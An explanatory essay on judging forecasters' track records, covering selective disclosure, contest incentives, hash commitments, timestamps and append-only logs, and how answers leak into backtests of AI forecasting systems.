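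Jorion and Schwarz recommend ignoring a fund's history from before it joined a database, even though this discards some honest history. It makes sense to do the same with predictions that a forecaster kept private and revealed later. A private log of five years of excellent predictions may be genuine, but the forecaster might never have shown it if the predictions had been bad.

### Judged only after disasters

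The public tends to ask about forecasts after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) lists headlines from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, such as The Guardian's "He told us so", and others blaming weather services for storms. An extreme case followed the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and the scientists were not finally cleared until 2015.

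If people judge forecasts only after disasters, the best strategy is to predict disaster all the time. Lerch and colleagues show this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster knows in advance and an unpredictable part, which accounts for two-thirds of the variance. The best forecaster reports the known part, an uninformed forecaster always says 0, and an extremist always adds 2.5 to the known part. The table shows their average squared errors, where lower is better.

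| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only the highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but comes first when only the highest outcomes count. An outcome usually ends up in the top 5% partly because of unforeseeable luck. In this simulation, when the outcome is 2, the best possible forecast averages only 0.67. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday. If the manager checks the sales forecast only on such days, the forecast will always seem too low, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

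Forecasters of yes-or-no events have the same incentive as on questions that settle early. If an event has true probability q, and people check the forecast after every disaster but only a fraction w of the time when nothing happens, the best report under the Brier score is again

q / (q + (1 − q)w)

If a crash has a 5% chance each year, and people check the forecast after every crash but after only one calm year in 20, the best report is 51%. If they never check after calm years, the best report is 100%. Hoga and Lehmann point out that both problems arise because some outcomes count for more than others.

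The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcome almost entirely predictable, the best forecaster also ranked first on the extreme cases.

The simplest remedy is to choose cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. To judge a pundit who called the 2008 crash, you would collect every crash warning the pundit had given and count how many came true. Unlike choosing by outcome, this doesn't make a calibrated forecaster look biased.

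Readers who care mainly about disasters can also use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, which emphasizes them. It adds up the Brier scores for the forecast probabilities of exceeding each level above a chosen cutoff. Every occasion is scored, including those without a disaster, so false alarms still count. In the simulation, the best forecaster scored 0.018, the uninformed one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575 (lower is better).

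Weighted scores work only for forecasters who give probabilities for the whole range of outcomes. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious equivalent for a forecast that is a single number, and even less can be done with a vague one such as "a crash is coming". They also found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts was right, so an ordinary score over all cases will often be enough.

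### Prizes for first place

A contest that rewards only the winner also leads people to look at one forecaster out of many. Contestants know this in advance and can adjust their forecasts. MacKay's football tournaments showed that contestants gain by exaggerating when they are behind and by being cautious when they are ahead. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that these distortions do not always fade when a contest has enough questions, though many people have assumed they do.

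Suppose two contestants forecast an event that has a 20% chance of happening, and the better Brier score wins. One knows the chance is 20%, while the other knows nothing and believes it is 50%. If the uninformed contestant says 50%, they win only when the event happens, which is 20% of the time. They do better to toss a coin and say either 0% or 100%. The informed contestant's best reply is to say 0%, so neither contestant reports what they believe. The uninformed contestant then wins 35% of the time.

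With many events, a contestant who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. Suppose one contestant knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while the rest say roughly 50% every time. Monroe and colleagues prove that, with at least 32 events, the informed contestant does better by saying 30% and 70% than by being honest. Honest forecasts beat a rival who always says 50% only if more than 70% of the events turn out the way the informed contestant expects, while the more cautious forecasts win if more than 60% do.

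Contestants' forecasts can therefore be far from their true beliefs, however many questions there are. But the gain from hedging is tiny in this example. With 32 events, the honest contestant beats the rival more than 99.9% of the time, so someone with even a slight preference for honesty would have little reason to hedge.

Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants stay nearly truthful if each is quite uncertain about the final gap between their scores and thinks their own chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%. A slightly better score on any one question then raises the chance of winning by a nearly proportional amount, so the contestants do best by maximizing their expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, they do that by reporting honestly.

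Adding questions helps only while the contest stays close. If one contestant is even slightly better, the other will have almost no chance of winning a long enough contest and will again have a reason to gamble. The proof also covers only two contestants. In a larger field, each person has to beat the best of all the others, so even good forecasters have a reason to exaggerate their forecasts. Monroe and colleagues note that winners of real competitions have exaggerated theirs.

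They suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, so that fewer know they are far ahead or behind. They also conjecture that the best forecaster still usually wins when there are enough questions. If so, a contest can be a good way to find a skilled forecaster even when the forecasts submitted are a poor guide to what that forecaster believes.

### When silence is bad news

In theory, forecasters can't hide bad records for long, because audiences will become suspicious of anyone who doesn't show theirs. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate 1981 papers about sellers who know the quality of their goods.

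Suppose the quality of forecasters' records is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone can prove their own number. If nobody discloses, the audience assumes the average, 50, so everyone above 50 gains by disclosing. The audience then assumes that those still silent average 25, so everyone above 25 discloses too. This continues until silence is as damaging as the worst possible record, and the audience learns every forecaster's number without any rule that forces disclosure.

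Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument breaks down if some people have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. A forecaster with a bad record can then pass for someone who never kept one. Suppose a share u of forecasters have no record, and that they are as good on average as the rest. A forecaster with a record discloses it only if it is better than what the audience assumes about silent people. Solving for the point where the two are equal gives a cutoff, as a share of the scale, of

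√u / (1 + √u)

If a quarter of forecasters have no record, the worst third of those with records stay silent. Even if only 1% have no record, the worst 9% of those with records can hide among them. A sensible audience should still rate silent forecasters below the average of 50, but not at zero. If a quarter have no record, it should rate the silent ones at 33.

Both arguments assume that the audience draws sensible conclusions from silence. The money that flowed into incubated funds suggests that many investors didn't ask how many other funds the company had started. Promoters can hide far more from such an audience than Dye's model predicts.

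Forecasters can prove that they made a particular forecast by pointing to a dated article, but it is much harder to prove that they made no others. Someone who made ten forecasts and got them all right looks the same as someone who made 30 and mentions only the ten that came true. The better forecaster would like to reveal the full count but can't prove it, so the chain of disclosures that Grossman and Milgrom describe never starts. Readers have to guess how many forecasts a forecaster made, and a 10% suspicion of many hidden ones is enough to make a perfect record almost worthless. Many pundits have never counted their predictions, so failing to give a total is not a sign of dishonesty.

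Forecasters can remove much of this doubt by saying in advance what they will forecast. If someone announces in January that they will publish forecasts on 50 listed questions and later discusses only ten, readers know to ask about the other 40. Sealing predictions in advance only helps as much if the forecaster also says how many there are, since they could seal hundreds and open only the one that came true.

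## Proving when a forecast was made

A forecaster who publishes every prediction immediately, on a site run by someone else, has little left to prove about dates. But some forecasters want to keep a forecast secret and still get credit for it later. In November 2009, a research group at ETH Zurich believed it had found three financial assets in price bubbles, and in December it added a fourth. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) explain that they were withholding the names until the following May to avoid problems of liability, ethics and speculation. In the meantime, they published a short code for each forecast document so that anyone could later check that it hadn't been changed.

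### When secrecy is worth the cost

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, as when a respected economist predicts that a bank will fail and that might start a run on it. Secrecy also protects valuable ideas. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which introduced many of the methods described here, points out that inventors could prove they were first without disclosing their invention. In a contest, sealed forecasts stop people from copying strangers, but teammates can still share theirs. According to the Ethereum Blog, the published code even helps them collude, because each can use it to check that the other is telling the truth.

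A forecast can't warn anyone while it is sealed. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that has been sealing forecasts since November 2025 of the next eruption of Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano about 500 km off the coast of Oregon. The team wants to prevent premature speculation and to judge all its forecasts together. Secrecy is reasonable for a volcano in the deep ocean, but it would be hard to defend for one above a city.

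When a forecast is sealed, readers also cannot point out a vague question while it can still be fixed. A forecaster can avoid this by publishing the question, deadline and resolution criteria, and sealing only the probability.

### Sealing a forecast with a hash

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common choice, produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the text gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code to the text, or to find two texts with the same code. Publishing the code therefore commits the forecaster to the text, which is why cryptographers call it a hash commitment. It takes four steps:

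1. Write out the forecast in full, including your name.
2. Add a long string of random characters.
3. Compute the code and publish it.
4. After the outcome, publish the forecast and the random characters, so that anyone can recompute the code and compare.

The random characters keep the forecast secret. Without them, a reader who suspects that the sealed text is "Yes" or "No" can compute the codes for both words and see which one matches. If the text is a known question followed by a whole-number percentage from 1% to 99%, there are only 99 codes to try. Seven such forecasts sealed together allow about 93 trillion combinations, which a computer trying ten billion a second could check in under three hours. Adding 32 random bytes multiplies the number of possibilities by about 10⁷⁷.

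If a forecaster seals "7" followed by random characters that start with "0", they could later claim to have sealed either 7% or 70%. Putting a colon between the forecast and the random characters prevents this.

The commitment depends on the strength of the hash function. A forecaster who could find two texts with the same code, one with the forecast "Yes" and the other "No", could reveal whichever came true. Sornette and colleagues first used an older function called MD5, and added SHA-2 codes four days later because of concern that MD5 was vulnerable. If the function is weak, random characters in the text make this cheating easier, because the forecaster can keep changing them until two codes match.

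### Trusted timestamps

A code on the forecaster's own blog doesn't prove when a forecast was made, since the forecaster can edit the blog. Haber and Stornetta compare the problem to dating an invention. An inventor can write daily entries in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and have a notary stamp it regularly. Digital files have no bound pages and can be changed without leaving a mark.

The simplest solution is a service that keeps copies of documents and records when it received them. Haber and Stornetta object that the service could read the documents, lose them or run out of storage. Clients can avoid these problems by sending only hashes. The service adds the time to each hash, signs the result and returns it for the client to keep, so the service doesn't have to store anything. But the service could still sign a false date to help a friend.

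One remedy for backdating is to link the service's certificates. Each one has a number and includes the hash from the previous client's request, and each client also learns who came next. To backdate a forecast to March, the service would have to insert its hash into the certificate that followed it in March, which another client already has. A reader who doubts the date can ask that client for the certificate, then ask the next client, and continue along the chain. The service can cheat only by inventing a chain of fake clients long enough that the reader stops checking.

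In their second scheme, the document's own hash determines which users must sign as witnesses. A cheat would have to keep altering the document until its hash selected only dishonest witnesses. If 10% of users are dishonest and 20 must sign, this takes about 10²⁰ attempts on average. Even if 90% are dishonest, requiring 500 signatures raises the number to about 10²³.

Publicity can replace some of the checking needed to prove when a forecast was made. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) suggest combining many hashes into one and printing it in a newspaper, because libraries everywhere keep copies. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used linked time-stamping since 1995 and has published its hashes in the New York Times.

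A hash function that is safe today may not be safe in 2060, so someone making a very long-range forecast should timestamp it again with a stronger method before the old one fails. The new timestamp has to cover the document and the old certificate together, because once someone can find two texts with the same code, the old certificate fits both. The 1991 paper suggested renewing only the certificate, an error that Bayer and colleagues corrected.

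### Anchoring a forecast in Bitcoin

OpenTimestamps is a free service that records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger with copies on computers around the world, instead of in a newspaper. Each block of Bitcoin transactions includes a time, which Peter Todd, who created the service, estimates is very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. The service can be free because it combines thousands of hashes into one and puts it in a single Bitcoin transaction. Each user gets a file showing how their hash leads to the block. The servers can go offline, but they can't be used to forge a date, because that would require changing the block.

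A Bitcoin block usually takes a few hours to include the code, which can be too late. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used OpenTimestamps for its research plans. For four steps of the study, the block came before the first results. For three others, it came 5 to 22 minutes after them, so only the researchers' own logs show that they wrote the plans first. A forecaster should finish sealing a forecast at least a day before the outcome could become known.

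Many researchers still rely on records they control. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), an AI study, the team kept the hashes of its research plans in its own private repository, and for two experiments the first version of the plan was saved together with the results. *Layered Mutability* (2026) acknowledges that dates in a private repository are "self-asserted" until a neutral archive has a copy.

A timestamp shows that a text existed by a certain date, but the text could be much older. To show that it is recent, the writer can include something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices. Forecasters rarely need to do this, since they usually get less credit for a forecast that looks more recent than it is.

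### Append-only logs

While a timestamp protects a single text, an append-only log protects a whole list by making it obvious if anyone removes or changes an earlier entry. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the digital certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they never asked for. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling observe in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the same method could log any kind of data.

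The log is a hash tree. Suppose it contains seven forecasts with the codes C1 to C7. The operator joins C1 and C2 and hashes them to get C12, does the same with C3 and C4 to get C34, and then joins and hashes C12 and C34 to get C1234. The operator combines C5, C6 and C7 into C567 in the same way. Hashing C1234 and C567 together gives the root, a single code that depends on every word of all seven forecasts.

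A reader can ask the operator for two kinds of proof:

- An inclusion proof shows that a forecast is in the log. For the fourth forecast, the operator supplies C3, C12 and C567. The reader hashes the forecast to get C4, combines it with C3 to get C34, adds C12 to get C1234, and adds C567 to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the forecast is in the log. With a million forecasts, this takes only 20 codes.
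- A consistency proof shows that an old version of the log is the beginning of the new one. A reader who saved the root when there were four forecasts has C1234. The operator supplies C567, and the reader combines the two and compares the result with the new root. If the operator has changed the second forecast from 90% to 10%, C1234 will have changed as well, and the reader's calculation will not match.

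Researchers needed old copies of the entire I/B/E/S database to discover that stock recommendations in it had been altered. With a hash tree, a saved 64-character root would have been enough to show that something had changed, but they would still have needed the copies to find out what.

An operator could also accept a forecast and then leave it out of the log. Certificate Transparency logs discourage this by returning a signed receipt for each submission. If the entry never appears, the receipt is evidence against the operator.

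### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can still create a split view by keeping two logs that show the same forecast as 80% to one group of readers and 20% to another. Both logs pass every inclusion and consistency check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't detect a split view, so users have to trust the operator unless they have some other way to compare what they see.

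Putting the root in Bitcoin doesn't solve the problem either, because the operator can timestamp both roots. Printing the root in one agreed place in a newspaper works, as long as everyone looks there.

Outside witnesses are another solution. A witness keeps a record of the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two, so an honest witness never signs both versions of a split log. The witness doesn't need to read or store the forecasts. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, readers can check for enough witnesses' signatures before they trust an inclusion proof. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) shows that witnesses can prevent split views, whereas other methods only detect them afterwards.

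Some witnesses may be dishonest and sign both versions, so readers need to require enough signatures that only one version can pass. According to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a logging project, the operator's best strategy is to show each version to half of the honest witnesses and get every dishonest one to sign both. If three of ten witnesses are dishonest, the seven honest ones split into groups of three and four, so one version gets six signatures and the other seven. If readers require seven, at most one version can pass, and the honest witnesses can still approve a genuine log when the others refuse to sign. With four dishonest witnesses, both versions could get seven signatures, so readers would have to require eight, which the six honest witnesses could not provide by themselves. The system works only if fewer than a third of the witnesses are dishonest.

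### What the tools leave open

| Tool | What it proves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The opened text matches the published code | When the code appeared |
| Timestamp | The text existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since | Whether the forecaster timestamped other forecasts |
| Append-only log | Nobody has changed or removed earlier entries | Whether other readers see the same log |
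| Log with witnesses | All readers see the same log | Whether the forecaster also uses other logs or other names |

None of these tools shows who wrote a forecast. Anyone can copy a published code and claim it, so the sealed text should include the forecaster's name. A digital signature helps, but it shows only that someone with the signing key approved the text.

The tools also can't make a forecast clear enough to grade. When Sornette and colleagues opened their documents in May 2010, they concluded that the Brazilian stock index and gold had left their bubbles within the forecast periods. The bond index had changed course just before they published, and cotton was still rising. The codes prove that they didn't change the forecasts, but they had a lot of freedom in grading them because they had not defined success when they sealed the documents, and part of their evidence was a "bubble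 index" they had developed more recently.

### Sealing many and opening one

The most serious weakness is that sealing many predictions takes almost no effort. A pundit can seal twelve documents, each naming a different month for the start of the next recession, and open only the one that turns out to be right. That document's timestamp is genuine and its text is unchanged. Todd gives a similar example, in which someone who wants to prove what a colleague said in an online chat could have timestamped two conflicting transcripts in advance.

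The same gap affects research, because a timestamp can't reveal experimental runs that nobody declared. A 2026 study, *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, used both a commercial timestamping service and OpenTimestamps, and 71 of its 76 OpenTimestamps proofs had reached the Bitcoin blockchain. Even so, it claims only that the timestamps protect the "declared run" of the experiment.

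Putting all the forecasts in one document is a simple defence against selective disclosure. The second round of the bubble experiment, described in a 2010 volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, put forecasts for seven assets in a single sealed file, which the group opened on the promised date. Readers can check a single hash of a whole file only if they have the whole file. With a hash tree, the forecaster can open one entry with an inclusion proof and keep the rest hidden. Bundling also doesn't show whether the forecaster has sealed other files.

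**Numbered entries.** If a forecaster numbers every seal in one public series, a reader who sees only one opened can ask about the rest. Lei and colleagues do this with their volcano forecasts, and each update of their public document repeats all the earlier codes. By 8 November 2026 it listed twelve. They aim for one forecast a month, but the list shows that they missed October and then issued two a week apart in November.

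Numbering shows how many forecasts are missing but doesn't reveal their contents, so forecasters can also promise to open everything. Sornette and colleagues announced the opening date in advance and said they weren't running a similar experiment elsewhere. Lei and colleagues promise to open everything after the next eruption, or "at a later date" if the forecasts prove wrong. Their promise is weaker because nobody knows when the opening will happen.

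Nobody can force a forecaster to open a sealed forecast, but a scorer can remove the reason to keep one closed by giving any forecast still sealed after the deadline a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Opening a forecast then never makes the score worse. The rule is harsh on forecasters who lose the file they need to open a seal, but keeping a second copy is easy.

Some forecasts may be too sensitive to reveal even years later. In that case, a public source of random numbers can choose a sample that the forecaster must reveal. The 2026 draft of nocherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification* describes how to do this. The forecaster submits a list of hashes and a percentage to reveal. The service records them and waits for the next output from a random-number source such as drand, which publishes one every three seconds. It then combines each entry's hash with that output to decide whether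 the entry is chosen, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The forecaster can't predict the draw or influence which entries it picks.

The table shows the chance that a forecaster with a given number of failures escapes having to open any of them.

| Failures among the sealed forecasts | 10% draw | 25% draw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.005 | less than 0.000001 |

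A 10% draw will probably expose someone who hides dozens of failures, but it can easily miss someone who hides five. The average score of the drawn forecasts is an unbiased estimate of the average for the whole list, but a 10% draw from 200 forecasts gives only about 20, too few to measure skill precisely. Adding forecasts that the forecaster opens voluntarily doesn't solve this, because they may be the best ones, so the specification labels them separately from the drawn ones.

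A forecaster with 20 failures can get around the draw by resubmitting the same list until none of the failures is chosen, which takes about eight attempts on average. To expose this, nocherry's servers report how many submissions each signing key has made in the past hour and month. By default, the servers delete their records after a month, but many forecasts take much longer to resolve. nocherry is mainly designed for people who publish tests for AI systems. A version for forecasters would need to keep its records for years, which the specification allows.

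All three remedies fail if one person can forecast under many names. A promoter could seal a different answer under each name, open them all on time, and publicize only the best record. Preventing this requires some outside check on identity, because cryptography can show that the same key signed two forecasts but not that two keys belong to different people.

### Sealed-prediction services

In 2026 a LessWrong user called George launched a website for sealed predictions. A user writes a public teaser, a secret claim and a date on which to reveal it. The site encrypts and stores the claim, and publishes a SHA-256 code computed from the claim and some random characters. On the chosen date it automatically publishes the claim and the random characters. Users can't delete claims, because George wanted to stop people from making many similar ones and removing those that failed.

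The site's main strength is that it opens claims automatically, so forecasters can't keep embarrassing ones sealed. This requires that someone other than the forecaster be able to decrypt them. George, who writes under a pseudonym, admits to being the only person with the access needed to read claims early. The text also passes through an OpenAI moderation service before the site seals it. Timed-release encryption would remove the need to trust an operator, but George doesn't consider it mature enough to use.

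George also decided against using a blockchain, so a claim's date depends on the site's own records unless someone has saved the code elsewhere. A user who wants stronger evidence can timestamp the code with OpenTimestamps. Users enter claims as free text and don't have to give a probability or resolution criteria. They vote on the revealed claims, and three AI models judge whether the claims came true. Users may vote for claims because they are popular or surprising, so votes are a poor substitute for a proper score.

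Foresight Arena is a contest for AI forecasting systems. Participants forecast a set of about seven questions from the prediction market Polymarket and submit a salted hash of their forecasts to a public blockchain before a deadline. They then reveal the forecasts, and a program on the blockchain checks and scores them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) say in *Foresight Arena* that the resulting record can't be falsified or selectively reported.

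The first part of this claim is much better supported than the second. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe no penalty for participants who never reveal a forecast, so someone who sees news after the deadline that makes their forecast look wrong can stay silent. Anyone can also register any number of blockchain addresses. Suppose a developer enters 128 agents that each move the market's price up or down by 7 percentage points at random. After 350 questions with true probabilities near 50%, the best agent would be expected to beat the market's Brier score by about 0.005. In their simulation, the three strongest agents beat it by 0.003 to 0.005.

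| Record | Evidence for the date | What brings failures to light |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasting site | The site's database | Forecasts are on the site from the start |
| George's site | The site's database and any saved codes | Automatic opening on a fixed date |
| Axial Seamount forecasts | Dated versions in a public archive | A promise and a numbered list |
| Foresight Arena | A public blockchain | Participants choose whether to reveal |
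| nocherry (draft) | Signed receipts from several servers | A random draw, which nobody can enforce |

On an ordinary site such as Good Judgment Open, the database is usually the only evidence of what someone forecast and when. If the operator altered it, users would have little more than screenshots to prove the change. An operator has little reason to falsify one user's forecast, but large changes can happen by accident, as the errors in I/B/E/S show. Still, forecasters have far fewer chances to hide failures on these sites, which publish the questions with their resolution criteria and keep the misses alongside the hits. A few hundred forecasts on such a site are better evidence of skill than one perfectly timestamped file, because the file's author may have sealed fifty others without revealing them.

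A site could get most of the benefits of both approaches by timestamping its whole database every night. Haber and Stornetta proposed that companies timestamp a daily log of their documents, which would also reveal whether any had been destroyed. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd has timestamped the archive's 750 million files, so that not even the archive can change them unnoticed. A forecasting site would need one hash a day, and its forecasters would have no extra work.

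## Judging AI forecasting systems

AI forecasting systems usually combine a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text, with a search engine. Developers often can't wait for future events, so they test their systems on past ones, where a timestamp can't prove that the forecast came before the event. A developer can run a system on thousands of past questions in a day and create hundreds of versions of it for little money. The developer can also replace the underlying model overnight and keep the system's name, so last year's record may belong to a system that no longer exists.

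### How answers leak into a backtest

In a backtest, a system forecasts questions whose answers are already known, using only information from before a chosen date. A language model can be tested this way on the last election if its training data ended before the vote and nothing else reveals the result, whereas a person would usually already know who won. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways later information leaks in.

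The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A system that can tell it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is No, because a Yes could not have been settled yet. The answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced in a similar way. Testers can avoid this by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been settled by the time of the test.

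Writing questions afterwards from news reports introduces a different clue to the answers, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that even simple classifiers could use such clues to correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset.

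A model's stated knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, is also unreliable. GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and normally answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a good guess, since by October the press was already discussing a visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing only on events from after the model's release, or at least a few months after the stated cutoff.

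Search engines are the biggest problem in backtesting AI forecasters because they can return information from after the cutoff date. Many backtests restrict searches to pages dated before the cutoff, but a page can change without its date changing. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, collecting about 100 pages for each. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

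One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The date filter let through a missile database first published in 2017, whose editors kept adding launches through 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. One page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the date printed on a page doesn't always help.

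El Lahib and colleagues then gave a language model different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025.

| Pages the model received | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong hints or the answer | 0.108 |

The pages without leaks barely helped, so nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from leakage. The experiment exaggerates the effect of leakage on a typical backtest because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. The same model also judged which pages leaked, so it may have made the same mistakes in both roles.

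Date checks can't catch all leakage. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, an article about the Electoral College ranked near the top, although the date had no strong link to American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The article really was from before 2020, but Google's current ranking pushed it up.

Developers have tried filtering search results. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a date filter, then has a language model check the text of each remaining page for information from after the cutoff. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that flags facts in the forecast that may come from after the cutoff and makes the model answer again without them. This can remove a leaked fact from the written reasoning, but the new forecast may still be biased towards an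 outcome the model learned in training.

Filtering can also introduce bias. Suppose an article pointed to the wrong outcome and its editors later added the correct one. The filter discards the whole article, including the misleading part that a forecaster would have read at the time, so the system looks more accurate than it would have been.

### Replaying the past from a fixed archive

A safer method is to save the pages before the events happen. According to El Lahib and colleagues, the company FutureSearch built a test that returns only pages saved before each question resolved. The test still used live Google results to rank those pages, so the "jan 6" problem remained.

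*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces live search with an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, taken from fixed monthly copies. The questions are resolved markets from Polymarket. For each one, the database returns only posts written before a cutoff, which is the day before the market closed or the last day of the archive, whichever came first. Ye and colleagues tested nine models released before the test period. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of them, and the best went from 0.234 to 0.179. Searching helped with sports and awards but hurt forecasts of which song would top the Billboard chart, because the models treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence.

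The choice of markets makes these results hard to generalize. A program that knew each market's outcome rated how strongly earlier Reddit posts supported that outcome, and the researchers kept only markets with the top rating. Real forecasters also face questions on which early discussion is thin or wrong, so the test probably overstates how much Reddit helps.

Ye and colleagues also balanced the answers, so that 49% of the final 216 markets ended in Yes, compared with 17% of the original pool. A forecaster who always said 17% would score 0.14 on the original pool but 0.35 on the balanced set, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The balanced set therefore penalizes a system that has learned how rarely such markets end in Yes.

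*FutureSim* replays the first three months of 2026 one day at a time. Its agents, AI systems that can use tools and take many steps by themselves, answer 330 questions written from Al Jazeera articles. They can search about seven million saved news articles, and each simulated day adds the articles published on that date. They have no access to the live internet, which could reveal outcomes. When the developers tried the Brave search engine, an agent on a simulated 30 January found a page listing the medallists in an Olympic ski race held on 8 February.

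The developers dropped questions that models could answer confidently from information available in June 2025, and questions that models got wrong in April 2026 with full web access. The first filter makes the test harder than an ordinary set of questions. The best agent, GPT-5.5, got 25% right, but this can't be compared with accuracy on other questions.

Replays also stop being valid tests once newer models' training data covers the period. Before then, a developer can keep adjusting a system until it does well on the same past questions. FutureSim's developers reduced this risk by tuning their own software on a separate set of questions from May to August 2025.

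Even a leak-free replay may cover only a few independent events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test set in 2023, when the 2024 presidential election looked like a 50/50 contest, with questions about American politics in 2025. A system that picks one winner and bases every other answer on that guess has an even chance of an excellent score, and is much more likely to rank first than a calibrated rival. A developer with two copies of the system can have each pick a different winner and publish only the results of the copy that was right.

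### What FutureSim's scores reward

FutureSim's agents name up to five possible answers to each question and give each a probability. The Brier skill score is one minus the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. An agent that gives 55% to the right team and 25% and 10% to two others scores 1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725. An agent that gives no answer scores 0, and one that gives 100% to a wrong answer scores −1.

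If S(t) is this score on day t, and the question is open for T days, the two scores are

time-weighted score = 100 × sum over questions of [sum of S(t) over the open days ÷ T]

peer score = 100 × sum over questions of [sum of (S(t) − average S(t) of the other agents) over the open days ÷ T]

Suppose a question is open for four days. An agent makes no forecast on the first day, then scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 on the other three. Its time-weighted score is 100 × 1.2 / 4 = 30. If the other agents averaged 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 over the four days, its peer score is 100 × 0.2 / 4 = 5.

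The time-weighted score rewards agents for finding the right answer early and penalizes early mistakes more heavily. It also rewards answering every question, because an honest forecast never has a negative expected score. If an answer has probability q and the agent reports p, that answer adds 2qp − p² on average, which is highest when p equals q and negative when p is more than twice q. Every model except GPT-5.5 had a negative average at the start, so its overconfident forecasts scored worse than making no forecast. Like other averages over elapsed days, the score can also reward exaggeration on questions that settle early.

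The developers say the peer score encourages agents to add something new to the group's forecast. But like other scores that subtract the average, it also rewards copying. When three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 could see their average forecast, their predictions converged, even though the developers had told the models about the peer score. Converging may have been a sensible response to the score.

### ForecastBench and the market price

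Asking about events that haven't happened yet removes the risk that the answer has leaked. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that releases 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, come from templates applied to datasets. Developers get the questions 24 hours before the deadline, which makes answering them by hand impractical.

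Every system must answer every question. If a forecast is missing, the scorers fill in 50% for a dataset question and the crowd's forecast as of the deadline for a market question. Karger and colleagues admit that using the crowd's forecast may seem generous, but a system could copy the same number from the market's website.

ForecastBench gives everyone in a round the same questions, and adjusts scores for difficulty to compare systems from different rounds. The adjustment matters especially for the human benchmark, because ForecastBench last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, when they clearly beat the best model (p < 0.001). Comparing them with a 2026 system requires an estimate of how much harder or easier the newer questions are.

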